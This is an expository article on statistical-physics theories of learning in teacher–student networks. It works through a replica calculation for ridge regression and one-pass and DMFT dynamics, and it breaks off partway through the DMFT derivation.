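# Replica and dynamical mean-field theories of learning in teacher–student neural networks

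## The teacher–student model and the two kinds of theory

In a teacher–student model, a neural network with fixed weights (the teacher) labels random inputs, and a second network (the student) trains on the labelled examples. The student generalises well if its outputs match the teacher's on inputs outside the training set. Physicists have used this setting since the late 1980s to calculate how generalisation depends on the number of examples. They have two kinds of theory for it. The replica method, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets, gives the properties of a typical student that fits a given set of examples. Dynamical theories, including dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), follow the student's weights during training.

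Theorists invent a teacher so that they can compute generalisation error. Training lowers the error on the training examples, which Gabrié (2019), in *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks*, describes as a surrogate for the population risk, the expected error over all possible inputs. Nobody can write down the input distribution for photographs or text, so the population risk can't be calculated. A theorist who chooses both the input distribution and the teacher's rule can often calculate it. Statisticians have long bounded the worst case instead, but Gabrié considers the traditional bounds overly pessimistic. Teacher–student calculations give typical values, but Gabrié notes that the older ones cover only simple architectures and synthetic data.

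### Why a few overlaps are enough

Take inputs x with d independent entries, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear teacher with weight vector u produces the label

y = u·x/√d + σζ,

where ζ is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. A linear student with weight vector w outputs w·x/√d. Its excess generalisation error ε is the average squared difference between its output and the teacher's noiseless output on a new input; the total error adds σ². Since the entries of x are independent and have unit variance, the average over x takes one line:

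ε = |w − u|²/d = Q − 2R + T, with Q = w·w/d, R = w·u/d and T = u·u/d.

(Some papers put a factor ½ in front.) Q, R and T are overlaps, or normalised scalar products of weight vectors. T depends only on the teacher's weights, which are fixed, so the student's error depends on its own weights only through Q and R, even if it has a million of them. Physicists call such quantities order parameters.

The perceptron, a single unit that outputs only the sign of w·x, has the same property. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives its error by projecting the input onto the plane that contains w and u. The projection points in a uniformly random direction, and student and teacher disagree when it falls into either of two wedges, each as wide as the angle θ between the two weight vectors. The probability of a wrong label is therefore

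ε = θ/π = (1/π) arccos(R/√(QT)).

A student whose weight vector is at right angles to the teacher's is wrong half the time. The error falls slowly as the vectors align, and at a cosine of 0.9 the student still mislabels about 14% of new inputs.

The argument also holds for networks with hidden units. Each hidden unit depends on the input only through its pre-activation, the scalar product of the input with the unit's weight vector. For Gaussian inputs, the pre-activations of the student and teacher are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) use this to write the error as a function of overlaps and output weights in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*. With four hidden units in each network and fixed output weights, training can change 26 overlaps, however large d is.

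This is useful because, for large d, the overlaps vary little from one run or data set to the next, a property physicists call self-averaging. When every training step uses a new random example, one step changes R by an amount of order 1/d. Over a number of steps proportional to d, the average parts of these changes add up to order 1, whereas the random parts largely cancel and leave a remainder of order √d × 1/d = 1/√d. Reents and Urbanczik (1998) made this heuristic argument rigorous in *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*. Their proof requires a limit on how large the steps can become on average; without it, the overlaps may converge only in probability. Goldt and colleagues later proved a bound of order 1/√d for two-layer networks with smooth, bounded activation functions, and a single training run at d = 784 lay close to their theoretical curve.

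These guarantees cover a number of steps proportional to d. In Reents and Urbanczik's bound, the permitted variance grows exponentially with the number of steps divided by d, so the bound does not control much longer runs. This matters for networks with quadratic activation functions, for example, where *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) notes that a student exactly orthogonal to the teacher stays where it is. A randomly initialised student has an overlap of order 1/√d with the teacher, which counts as zero in the limit, so the limiting equations alone do not determine when it starts learning.

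Self-averaging has a different origin when there is no training algorithm and we instead choose a student at random from those that fit the data well. The total weight of students with overlap R then typically scales like exp(d·φ(R)) for some function φ, so the overlap that maximizes φ has exponentially more weight than the others. At d = 1,000, a difference of 0.01 in φ changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000.

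### The typical student and the trained student

Hold n examples fixed, and let n and d grow together so that the sample ratio α = n/d stays constant. What is a typical well-fitting student like? To make "typical" exact, the theory gives every weight vector a probability that falls with its training loss L(w), summed over the examples:

P(w) = P₀(w) exp(−βL(w)) / Z.

This is the Gibbs distribution. P₀ is a reference distribution over weights, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and 1/β is the temperature. At very high temperature, the data hardly affect the distribution. As the temperature goes to zero, only the students with the lowest loss remain, and if many fit the data perfectly, P₀ determines their relative probabilities. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) treats ordinary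 loss minimisation by introducing a temperature and later making it small.

The quantities of interest can be derived from ln Z. For example, its derivative with respect to β is minus the average training loss. But Z depends on the random examples, and rare data sets can dominate its average, so the theorist has to average ln Z rather than Z. The replica method computes this average from the averages of integer powers of Z, where the nth power describes n copies of the student on the same data.

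Bayesian inference is a special case. The Gibbs distribution is the posterior distribution of the teacher given the data when the label noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the loss is half the sum of squared errors, P₀ is the distribution that generated the teacher's weights, and β = 1/σ². Given the data, the true teacher then behaves like one more draw from the posterior, and Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, explain that this symmetry makes the simplest version of the replica calculation correct. The expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, while the expected squared difference between a draw and the mean is just the variance. A student drawn at random from the posterior therefore has twice the excess squared error of the posterior average, which is the Bayes-optimal predictor. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives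 for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) also derives this factor of two.

Nothing so far involves a training algorithm. Someone who runs one wants to know which student it has produced after t steps, and that depends on the starting point, the step size and the order of the examples. The two questions meet in Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

dw/dt = −∇L(w) + √(2/β) ξ(t),

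where ξ is white noise, independent for each weight. (A non-uniform P₀ adds a term to the gradient.) Imagine a cloud of students that all follow this equation, with density p(w). The gradient carries the cloud downhill with a current −p∇L, and the noise spreads it from crowded to empty regions with a current −(1/β)∇p. The two cancel everywhere exactly when p is proportional to exp(−βL). So the Gibbs distribution is the stationary law of Langevin training, and if the dynamics has time to reach it, both theories must give the same answer.

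*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) writes such an equation for a teacher and a student with one nonlinear unit each. Its loss includes weight decay of strength 1/(gβ). Because the Gibbs distribution multiplies the loss by β, the decay term becomes a Gaussian prior whose variance g does not depend on temperature.

Practical algorithms are not guaranteed to reach a Gibbs distribution. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, assumed stochastic training that does. Leen and Moody (1992), in *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning*, showed that the stationary distributions of stochastic learning rules are generally not Gibbs distributions of the loss. The important case is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from one or a few examples. Its noise varies in strength by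 direction and depends on the current weights. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give this as the reason why training need not have an equilibrium description at all.

The two kinds of theory can give very different answers for the perceptron with weights restricted to ±1. Below α ≈ 1.245, exponentially many weight vectors reproduce all the teacher's labels. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that solve the problem outside a window from about α = 1.0 to 1.5, and concludes that they cannot be sampling from the equilibrium distribution. Gabrié and colleagues describe the likely reason. Typical solutions have no other solutions nearby, and numerical evidence indicates that successful algorithms end up in rare regions where solutions are dense. Those dense solutions also generalise better, so a calculation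 for the typical student overestimates the trained student's generalisation error here.

### Fresh examples and reused examples

The name "dynamical theory" covers two quite different calculations, and which one applies depends on whether training uses an example more than once.

In one-pass training, also called online learning, every step uses a fresh example. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) points out that this amounts to running SGD directly on the population risk. The fresh example is independent of the current weights, so the pre-activations are Gaussian with covariances equal to the current overlaps, and the average change in the overlaps depends on nothing else. For the linear student with learning rate η, the update is

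w ← w − (η/√d)(w·x/√d − y) x.

Inserting this into ε = |w − u|²/d, averaging over x and ζ, and measuring time t as the number of steps divided by d gives, for large d,

dε/dt = −η(2 − η)ε + η²σ².

For 0 < η < 2, the error decays exponentially to ησ²/(2 − η), which is nonzero because each step also fits some of the label noise. The rate of change depends only on the present error. Nonlinear networks require more overlaps and more complicated averages, but their order parameters also follow ordinary differential equations without memory.

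Now let the same n examples return again and again. When an example comes back, the weights already bear the trace of its earlier use, and the student's error on it is no longer representative of new inputs. The linear student shows how the closed equations fail. Without label noise, and with very small steps, training on a fixed set follows

dw/dt = −C(w − u),

where C is the average over the training set of the matrix x xᵀ. The rate of change of R now contains u·C(w − u)/d, which is not a function of the overlaps. The rate of change of that quantity contains C², the next one C³, and the chain does not stop. If n is much larger than d, C is close to the identity matrix and the problem goes away. At α = 4, though, the eigenvalues of C spread from about 0.25 to 2.25, so the student learns some directions nine times as fast as others, and two numbers cannot keep track of that.

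Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, listed what one-pass theory requires: a teacher, a very large input dimension, a finite number of hidden units, and a training set much larger than the number of updates. They called these "vital conditions", not ways to simplify the calculation. To show what happens without the last condition, they trained perceptrons on d/2 noiseless examples for 50d updates, so that each example came up about 100 times. The student's pre-activations were then clearly non-Gaussian on the training inputs but still Gaussian on new inputs, because a new input is independent of the weights. The formula for the generalisation error in terms of overlaps therefore still holds when data are reused, but the closed equation for how the overlaps change fails.

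DMFT is the theory for this second situation. It replaces the d coupled weights with one representative weight that obeys a random equation. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) derives such equations for a linear teacher and student at fixed n/d. They contain two terms in addition to those for unlimited data. One is a random term that comes from the particular training set and vanishes as n/d goes to infinity. The other, the memory term, is an integral over the earlier mismatch between student and teacher. The strength of the noise and the shape of the memory are determined by averages over the representative weight itself, so the solution has to be self-consistent. These averages enter through the correlation function, which measures how similar the weights are at two times, and the response function, which measures how a small push at one time affects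 them later. Solving the equations is computationally demanding, because a function of two times on a grid of 1,000 time steps has a million entries, whereas one-pass theory needs only a few numbers per step. Gabrié and colleagues call the numerical solution particularly challenging.

The literature also uses DMFT for a theory of very wide networks, in which the number of hidden units goes to infinity while the input dimension and the training set stay fixed. Its order parameters compare pairs of training examples at pairs of times. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) distinguishes this second use. From here on, DMFT means the theory for reused data in which n and d grow together.

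Which kind of training is more realistic depends on the model. Image classifiers are usually trained on the same data many times. Zhou and colleagues observe that one-pass training is close to current practice for large language models, where most inputs appear only once or twice.

### From the late 1980s to the revival

The equilibrium theory came first. John Hopfield's 1982 model of associative memory brought physicists to neural networks, and in 1988 Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida used replicas to calculate how many random labels a perceptron can store. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) replaced the random labels with those of a reference perceptron, which changed the question from storage to generalisation. Schwarze and Hertz extended the replica calculations to fully connected two-layer networks in 1993. Two years later Saad and Solla, and independently Biehl and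 Schwarze, published equations for one-pass learning in such networks. Saad and Solla found a long plateau in the error, which ends when hidden units specialise, each aligning with one teacher unit. Theories of learning with reused examples also existed by 2000, but Coolen and Saad wrote that explicit and relatively simple solutions were available only for linear learning rules.

Interest returned around 2018, as deep networks with far more parameters than examples generalised well and the usual bounds could not explain why. Gabrié and colleagues credit Agoritsas and co-workers (2018) with the DMFT of gradient descent for the perceptron, and Mignacco and co-workers (2020) with extending it to SGD. Mathematicians and physicists also began to prove results that the earlier literature had derived heuristically. Barbier and co-workers proved the replica result for the Bayes-optimal perceptron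 in 2018, and Goldt and colleagues proved the one-pass equations for two-layer networks in 2019. The restriction to a finite number of hidden units lasted longer. When the width grows in proportion to d, the number of overlaps diverges, so Zhou and colleagues now follow the distribution of the overlaps instead of each one.

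## A linear network at equilibrium: the replica calculation step by step

Ridge regression is the simplest model for demonstrating the replica method, and random-matrix theory gives its generalisation error independently, so the replica result can be checked. *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (Loureiro, 2024) traces the physicists' calculation of that error to papers by Hertz and Krogh from 1991 and 1992.

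The teacher and student are the linear ones from the previous section, with labels y = u·x/√d + σζ and n = αd examples. Write D for the noise variance σ², and let the teacher's weights have variance 1, so that u·u/d = 1. Ridge regression minimises

H(w) = ½ Σ (y − w·x/√d)² + (λ/2)|w|²,

where the sum runs over the training examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. As λ goes to zero, this becomes ordinary least squares.

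### From one student to s copies

With H as the loss, the normalisation of the Gibbs distribution is Z = ∫ exp(−βH(w)) dw. The free energy per weight is

f = −E ln Z / (βd),

where E ln Z is the average over random training sets. At zero temperature f is the lowest value of H divided by d, and at any temperature its derivative with respect to λ is half the mean squared weight.

*Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, by Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, uses coin tosses to illustrate why we average ln Z rather than Z. Toss N fair coins and let Y be 2 to the power of the number of heads. The mean of Y is 1.5^N, but a typical value is about 1.41^N. At N = 100 the mean is about 360 times the typical value, because rare sequences with unusually many heads dominate it. The mean of ln Y, however, matches its typical value.

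Unfortunately, ln Z is hard to average directly. For small s, Z^s = exp(s ln Z) is approximately 1 + s ln Z, which gives the replica identity

E ln Z = lim (E Z^s − 1)/s as s → 0.

The identity is valid, but the average of Z^s is easy to compute only when s is a positive integer. Z^s is then an integral over s copies (replicas) of the student, w₁ to w_s. The theorist finds a formula for positive integers s and then uses it for s close to zero.

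This argument has two mathematical flaws. First, a function's values at the integers do not determine it elsewhere. Adding sin(πs) leaves those values unchanged but changes the slope at zero, which is the quantity we want. Second, the identity requires taking s → 0 at fixed d and then d → ∞, but the calculation takes d → ∞ first. Loureiro gives these two steps as the main reasons the method remains heuristic, and considers most of the other manipulations justifiable with some additional work.

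### Averaging over the inputs

Take one training example. Copy a misses its label by

r_a = σζ − (w_a − u)·x/√d.

For given weights, and averaged over the random example, these residuals are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariances are

C_ab = D + Q_ab − R_a − R_b + 1, with Q_ab = w_a·w_b/d and R_a = w_a·u/d.

The diagonal entry C_aa is the total generalisation error of copy a. The average of exp(−½β Σ r_a²) is a Gaussian integral equal to det(I + βC)^(−1/2). The examples are independent, so the whole training set contributes this factor raised to the power n. This step is exact for Gaussian inputs at any d.

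The formula no longer contains the training data, and the copies, which were independent given the data, are now coupled through their overlaps. Steinberg, Adomaityte and colleagues illustrate this coupling in *Replica method for computational problems with randomness*. If the loss has one deep valley, all copies end up in it and resemble each other, so the coupling is strong. In a flat landscape, the copies are almost unrelated.

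There remains an integral over sd weights, but the integrand depends on them only through the overlaps. So we need the volume of weight space that corresponds to given values of Q and R. Remove from each copy its component along the teacher. The remainders have overlap matrix Q_ab − R_aR_b, and the volume grows as the determinant of that matrix to the power d/2. (The determinant is small when copies are nearly parallel, because few arrangements of the weights achieve that.) Up to constants,

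E Z^s ≈ ∫ exp(d·G(Q, R)) dQ dR,

G = −(α/2) ln det(I + βC) − (βλ/2) Σ Q_aa + ½ ln det(Q − RRᵀ).

The terms of G represent the fit to the data, the penalty and the volume. The integral runs over s(s + 3)/2 numbers, however large d is. Because d multiplies G in the exponent, the largest value of G dominates the integral when d is large. This saddle-point step is standard for a fixed integer s.

### The replica-symmetric ansatz

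G still depends on matrices with s rows, and a matrix with 0.01 rows has no meaning. The theorist has to guess the form of the solution so that s becomes an ordinary variable. Relabelling the copies leaves G unchanged, and the replica-symmetric ansatz assumes that the dominant overlaps have this symmetry too:

R_a = R, Q_aa = q + v, and Q_ab = q for any two different copies.

Here v is the variance of a weight within the Gibbs distribution for one training set. With E = q − 2R + 1, the matrix I + βC has the eigenvalue 1 + βv repeated s − 1 times and the eigenvalue 1 + βv + sβ(E + D) once. The volume term simplifies in the same way. Dividing by s and letting s go to zero gives

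g = −(α/2)[ln(1 + βv) + β(E + D)/(1 + βv)] − (βλ/2)(q + v) + ½[ln v + (q − R²)/v],

and E ln Z/d is the value of g where its derivatives vanish, up to a constant.

In ridge regression we can verify the ansatz by hand. H is quadratic, so its Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian centered on the ridge solution. Each copy is that solution plus independent noise, and the overlap between two copies varies only by order 1/√d. Bordelon and colleagues use the same Gaussian distribution to explain why the ansatz is natural for problems with a single minimum.

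The dominant point need not be a maximum of g. The number of pairs of copies, s(s − 1)/2, is negative when s lies between 0 and 1, and the rule for the overlap between copies then changes from maximising to minimising. Steinberg and colleagues tested this on a spin-glass model that they could also solve without replicas, where q is zero when the random interactions have strength J below 1, and q = 1 − 1/J above. Minimising as s → 0 recovers this result, whereas maximising would select each solution in the range of J where the other is correct. Ridge regression with λ > 0 has only one admissible stationary point, so there is no choice to make.

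### The saddle point and zero temperature

Write χ for βv. Setting the derivatives of g with respect to q, R and v to zero gives, after rearrangement,

1 = λχ + αχ/(1 + χ),

R = 1 − λχ,

q − R² = αχ²(E + D)/(1 + χ)².

The temperature has dropped out of these equations. As β goes to infinity, q and R stay constant and v = χ/β goes to zero, so all copies converge to the ridge solution. For other losses we have to assume this scaling, as Loureiro does on the grounds that the Gibbs distribution contracts around a unique minimum.

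At zero temperature E is the excess generalisation error of the ridge solution. Since E = (1 − R)² + (q − R²), the equations give

E = [λ²χ² + Dαχ²/(1 + χ)²] / [1 − αχ²/(1 + χ)²].

The first term in the numerator comes from the penalty, which shrinks the student's component along the teacher. The second comes from label noise.

The quantity χ also has a meaning of its own: it measures how far a weight moves, on average, in response to a small push. Suppose a student that has never seen a certain example outputs ω on it. Adding the example to the training set changes the output to the value z that minimises

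ℓ(y, z) + (z − ω)²/(2χ),

where ℓ is the loss on one example. A large χ means that the weights give way easily and the student can fit the label closely. For the squared loss ½(y − z)², the residual shrinks by a factor 1 + χ. The mean squared error on the training set is therefore (E + D)/(1 + χ)², compared with E + D on new examples.

### The error in numbers

Without a penalty and with α > 1, the first equation gives χ = 1/(α − 1), and the excess error becomes

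E = D/(α − 1).

At α = 2 and D = 1, the excess error is 1. The student then has R = 1 and q = 2, so its component along the teacher is exactly right, but noise has added an equally long component at right angles. The training error is 0.5 and the total error on new examples is 2. With two examples per weight and this much noise, least squares does no better than a student that ignores the data and always outputs zero, which also has an excess error of 1. As α falls towards 1, the error diverges, which is the peak in double descent.

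The best penalty is λ = D. With that choice, and Gaussian teacher weights, the ridge solution is the posterior average and therefore Bayes-optimal. The equations then simplify to E = Dχ and

E = 1/(1 + α/(D + E)).

The formula is easier to interpret as 1/E = 1 + α/(D + E), because inverse variances add when we combine independent measurements. The 1 is the inverse variance of a teacher weight before we see any data. The examples contribute α/(D + E), as if each measured the weight with noise of variance D plus a further disturbance of variance E from the student's errors in all its other weights.

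At α = 2 and D = 1 the equation becomes E² + 2E − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. Halving or doubling the penalty from its optimal value raises the error only to 0.46, but a penalty ten times too small or too large raises it to 0.73. The table lists the excess error at D = 1 for several sample ratios.

| α = n/d | Least squares | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.000 | 0.500 |
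| 2 | 1.000 | 0.414 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.099 |

Regularisation matters most when examples are scarce. With no label noise and a vanishing penalty, the error is 1 − α up to α = 1 and zero beyond, because d noiseless examples determine d weights.

### The same numbers from random matrices

The least-squares value has a short independent derivation. The error comes entirely from label noise, and its average is D times the trace of the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the n × d matrix whose rows are the inputs. For Gaussian inputs, this average is the identity matrix divided by n − d − 1. The exact excess error at finite size is then Dd/(n − d − 1), which tends to D/(α − 1) in the infinite-size limit. With 100 weights and 200 examples, the exact error is 1.01D and the limit is D, a difference of about one per cent.

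*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives the limit as σ²γ/(1 − γ) with γ = d/n, which is again 1 in our example. The formula also holds for non-Gaussian inputs if their entries are independent with a finite fourth moment, or are suitable linear mixtures of such entries. For the best ridge penalty, the paper writes the error in terms of the limiting eigenvalue distribution of XᵀX/n, which gives 0.414 at γ = ½. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, proved a formula for the total error, which here is √2, or 0.414 above the noise. Their simulations stayed close to the theory even with training sets of only 20 examples.

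The two methods agree analytically as well as numerically. In random-matrix theory, χ is the average diagonal element of (XᵀX/d + λI)⁻¹, and the equation for it is the first saddle-point equation above. The unjustified steps in the replica calculation therefore caused no error here, which is reassuring, although a quadratic loss is about the easiest test of them.

A practitioner usually doesn't know D and so can't compute the best λ. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* shows that choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a student on each example after training it on all the others, gives the same error in the limit as the best λ.

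Replicas are useful because random-matrix theory starts from an explicit formula for the trained weights, and most losses don't give one. In the replica calculation, changing the loss changes only the term for the fit to the data.

### When replica symmetry breaks

The symmetric ansatz fails if the Gibbs distribution splits into separate clusters of students. Two copies in the same cluster are then more alike than two copies in different clusters, so no single q describes both cases. Theorists usually divide the copies into groups, with one overlap inside a group and a smaller one between groups. If that fails too, they subdivide the groups again, sometimes infinitely many times.

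Non-convex losses are the obvious cause of replica symmetry breaking, since they can have many separate minima. Discrete weights can have a similar effect even when the loss is convex, because the midpoint between two students with weights ±1 is usually not an allowed student. An unrealisable rule, which no student can reproduce, makes symmetry breaking more likely because different students can approximate it in different ways, but it is not sufficient. With α > 1 and noisy labels, our linear student can't fit all its examples, yet its squared loss has only one minimum. Loureiro also points out that replica symmetry may hold for some parameter values of a model and fail for others.

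To detect a failure, the theorist perturbs the symmetric solution and looks at the second derivatives of G, its Hessian matrix. The revealing perturbations make some pairs of copies more alike and others less, without changing any copy's norm or its summed overlap with the rest. Call the change in the overlaps η_ab. In ridge regression, G changes by

−(1/4v²) [1 − αχ²/(1 + χ)²] Σ η_ab².

If the bracket is positive, G falls when the copies start to form groups, and the symmetric solution is stable. If it is negative, grouping raises G and the ansatz is wrong. The boundary between the two cases is the de Almeida–Thouless line.

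For ridge regression the bracket is always positive, because the first saddle-point equation keeps αχ/(1 + χ) at or below 1, and χ/(1 + χ) is less than 1. At α = 2 and D = 1, the bracket equals 0.5 without a penalty and 0.83 with the optimal penalty. It is also the denominator of E, and it approaches zero only as λ → 0 at α = 1, where the error diverges.

The formula also indicates why the symmetric solution can fail for other losses. The factor χ/(1 + χ) is the rate at which z − ω, the student's adjustment to fit an example, changes with ω. For a general loss, the test contains the average square of that rate. If the loss counts wrong labels, the student corrects a label only when the required adjustment is small enough. At the threshold z jumps, so the average square becomes infinite and the symmetric solution is unstable at zero temperature.

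Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Steinberg and colleagues warn that other valid solutions can exist far from a locally stable symmetric one. Discrete weights allow a second check. The entropy is then the logarithm of a number of students, so a calculation that gives a negative entropy has failed, regardless of the Hessian.

### Why the Bayes-optimal case is symmetric

Besides convexity, symmetry can come from the Gibbs distribution being the true posterior. The teacher then behaves like one more copy, as the previous section described, so the overlap between two copies has the same distribution as the overlap between a copy and the teacher. This is the Nishimori identity, and under replica symmetry it implies q = R.

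The ridge solution satisfies the identity q = R. At α = 2, D = 1 and λ = 1, both q and R are 0.586. Without the penalty, q is 2 and R is 1, so the identity fails for least squares and its replica symmetry follows from convexity alone.

To show that the overlap takes a single value, we need more than the Nishimori identity. We give the student a very weak extra measurement of each teacher weight. The overlap with the teacher is then, up to constants, the derivative of the average of ln Z with respect to the strength of the measurement. Both ln Z and its average are convex functions of that strength, apart from small corrections, and ln Z per weight hardly varies between data sets. When two convex functions nearly coincide, their slopes also nearly coincide at almost every point. The overlap with the teacher therefore settles on one value, and by the Nishimori identity so does the overlap between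 copies. This argument doesn't require a convex loss or continuous weights, but it applies to exact samples from the posterior, which an algorithm may be unable to produce.

### What an equilibrium calculation cannot report

The formulas for E contain α, D and λ, but not training time, initialisation or learning rate. For ridge regression with λ > 0, this omission matters little if training runs to convergence, because gradient descent with a small enough step reaches the same minimum from any initialisation.

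Without a penalty and with fewer examples than weights, many students fit the data perfectly, and the initial weights determine which one gradient descent reaches. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* includes a proof that gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm, which is the student described by the replica result for λ → 0. Gradient descent never changes the weights in directions that are absent from the data, so the final student keeps its initial weights in those directions. At α = 0.5 without noise, half of all directions are absent. Starting from zero then gives a final error of 0.5, matching the replica formula, whereas starting from random weights of variance 1 gives 1.0.

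Training time affects the error even when the minimum is unique. In the earlier least-squares example with α = 2 and D = 1, a student that starts from zero has an excess error of 1 both before training and after infinitely long training. In between, the error is lower, though it can't fall below 0.414 on average. The equilibrium calculation can't be used to determine when to stop training.

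## The same linear network during training: the dynamical calculation step by step

The equilibrium calculation gave the error of the ridge solution without reference to training. A dynamical calculation gives the error at every moment of training, and for the linear network we can again do each step by hand. We need only one equation if every training example is fresh, but we need DMFT if the network trains on a fixed set.

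### One pass over fresh examples

The student, teacher and label noise are as before: D is the noise variance, and the teacher's weights have variance 1. Write h = w − u for the vector of weight errors, so that E = |h|²/d is the excess generalisation error. On a new example, the student's output differs from the label by r = h·x/√d − σζ, and a training step changes the weights by −(η/√d) r x. The error then changes by

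ΔE = −(2η/d) r (h·x/√d) + (η²/d) r² (|x|²/d).

The example is new, so x is independent of h. Averaged over x and ζ, the product r(h·x/√d) equals E and r² equals E + D. For large d, |x|²/d is close to 1. If t is the number of examples divided by d, one step takes a time 1/d, and we recover the one-pass equation from the first section:

dE/dt = −(2η − η²)E + η²D.

Each weight changes by only about 1/√d, but the squares of d such changes add up to the same order as the linear term, so the term quadratic in the step has to be kept. *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (2026) keeps it in its one-pass equations for the same reason. The quadratic term limits how fast a student can learn, because it cancels the linear term at η = 2 and makes the error grow above that. Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues proved in *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (2023) that such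 differential equations describe one-pass SGD with overwhelming probability when the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples. Their proof also covers correlated inputs and several nonlinear models.

For a constant learning rate, the solution is

E(t) = E∞ + (E(0) − E∞) exp(−(2η − η²)t), with E∞ = ηD/(2 − η).

A large η learns quickly but leaves a high final error.

### What one pass costs

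At α = 2 and D = 1, the ridge solution with the best penalty gave an excess error of 0.414. For comparison, a one-pass student trained on the same number of examples has t = 2, and it starts from zero, so E(0) = 1. With η = 0.5, the final level is 1/3, and the error after 2d examples is 1/3 + (2/3)e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.48. The best constant learning rate, about 0.385, gives an error of 0.458.

The learning rate can also change during training. Minimising dE/dt over η at each moment gives

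η = E/(E + D), and then dE/dt = −E²/(E + D).

This greedy choice is also the best schedule overall. A student with a lower error can always copy the rates of one with a higher error and stay ahead, so there is never a reason to accept slower progress now. Integrating from E(0) = 1 gives

D/E + ln(1/E) = t + D.

At t = 2 and D = 1, the error is 0.453, hardly better than with the best constant rate, and η has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) uses the same kind of deterministic equations to treat learning-rate schedules as a control problem for a wider class of networks.

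For large t, the logarithm is small compared with t, so E ≈ D/t. The ridge formula 1/E = 1 + α/(D + E) gives E ≈ D/α for large α, so the two agree to leading order. The one-pass error exceeds the ridge error by about D(ln(α/D) − 1)/α², so the relative gap closes slowly. At D = 1, the one-pass error is 9% higher at α = 2, 14% higher at α = 10, and 4% higher at α = 100.

This agreement requires label noise. Without noise (D = 0), the best rate is η = 1 and the error is e^(−t). The error is still 0.37 after d examples, although d noiseless examples determine the teacher exactly. Each step fits the newest example but partly undoes the fit to earlier ones.

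Recursive least squares also processes the examples one at a time, and it arrives exactly at the ridge solution, so seeing each example only once is not why the SGD student loses information. But recursive least squares has to store a d × d matrix that summarises the past inputs, whereas the SGD student stores only its d weights. Reusing the examples is another way to recover the lost information.

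### Why a returning example creates memory

Now keep n = αd examples and train on all of them with very small steps, so that dw/dt is minus the gradient of the loss ½Σr². The error of weight i obeys

dhᵢ/dt = −(1/√d) Σ x_μi r_μ(t),

where the sum runs over the examples μ. All the weights affect all the residuals r_μ, and the residuals in turn drive all the weights. The cavity method untangles this by adding one example, and then one weight, to a system that is already very large. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, give a derivation for this model, which the next steps follow with a different unit of time.

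Suppose the student is training on its n examples, and take another example x₀ that is not among them. The student's residual on it is g(t) − σζ₀, with g(t) = h(t)·x₀/√d. Because x₀ is independent of h, g is Gaussian, and its covariance at two times is the correlation function

C(t, t′) = h(t)·h(t′)/d.

At equal times this is the excess error, so C(t, t) + D is the total generalisation error.

Now include x₀ in the training set. At time t′ the example pushes weight j by −x₀ⱼ r₀(t′)/√d. This is a tiny push, but the pushes on all the weights line up with x₀, so together they change the student's later output on x₀ by an amount of order 1. To find the change, multiply each push by its effect on each weight at time t, and then by x₀ᵢ/√d. The terms with i ≠ j have random signs and cancel. The rest give the response function

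R(t, t′) = (1/d) Σ ∂hᵢ(t)/∂fᵢ(t′),

where fᵢ(t′) is a small force on weight i at time t′. (With two time arguments, R means this function rather than the overlap with the teacher.) The residual on the example is therefore

r₀(t) = g(t) − σζ₀ − ∫ R(t, t′) r₀(t′) dt′,

where the integral runs over the past, from 0 to t.

The integral is a memory term. Earlier training on the example moved the weights towards fitting its label, including the noise, and the integral represents the part of that change that remains when the example is used again. In one-pass training each example is used only once, so the integral has no effect.

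### One representative weight

The other half of the argument adds one entry x_μ0 to every input and a corresponding weight, with error h₀, to the student. The residuals of the old system are independent of the new entries, so the force they exert on the new weight, ξ(t), is a sum of many independent terms and hence Gaussian. Its covariance is α times the correlation function of the training residuals.

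But the new weight also changes the residuals, each by x_μ0 h₀(t)/√d, and the changed residuals then act back on it. A shift in a residual doesn't stay constant, because training works to remove it. If K(t, t′) denotes how much of a shift made at time t′ shows at time t, the residual equation gives

K(t, t′) = δ(t − t′) − ∫ R(t, s) K(s, t′) ds,

where δ is an instantaneous pulse. Summing over the examples again leaves only the terms in which an example acts through its own residual, and we get

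dh₀/dt = −α ∫ K(t, t′) h₀(t′) dt′ + ξ(t).

The new weight is no different from the others, so every weight obeys this equation. A ridge penalty adds −λw₀ to the right-hand side. If R were zero, K would be a pure pulse and the deterministic part would be −αh₀(t), as it is when each example is used only once. The rest of K slows learning because examples that the student has partly fitted contribute less to the gradient.

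The equations now close. Differentiating the equation for h₀ with respect to a small force gives

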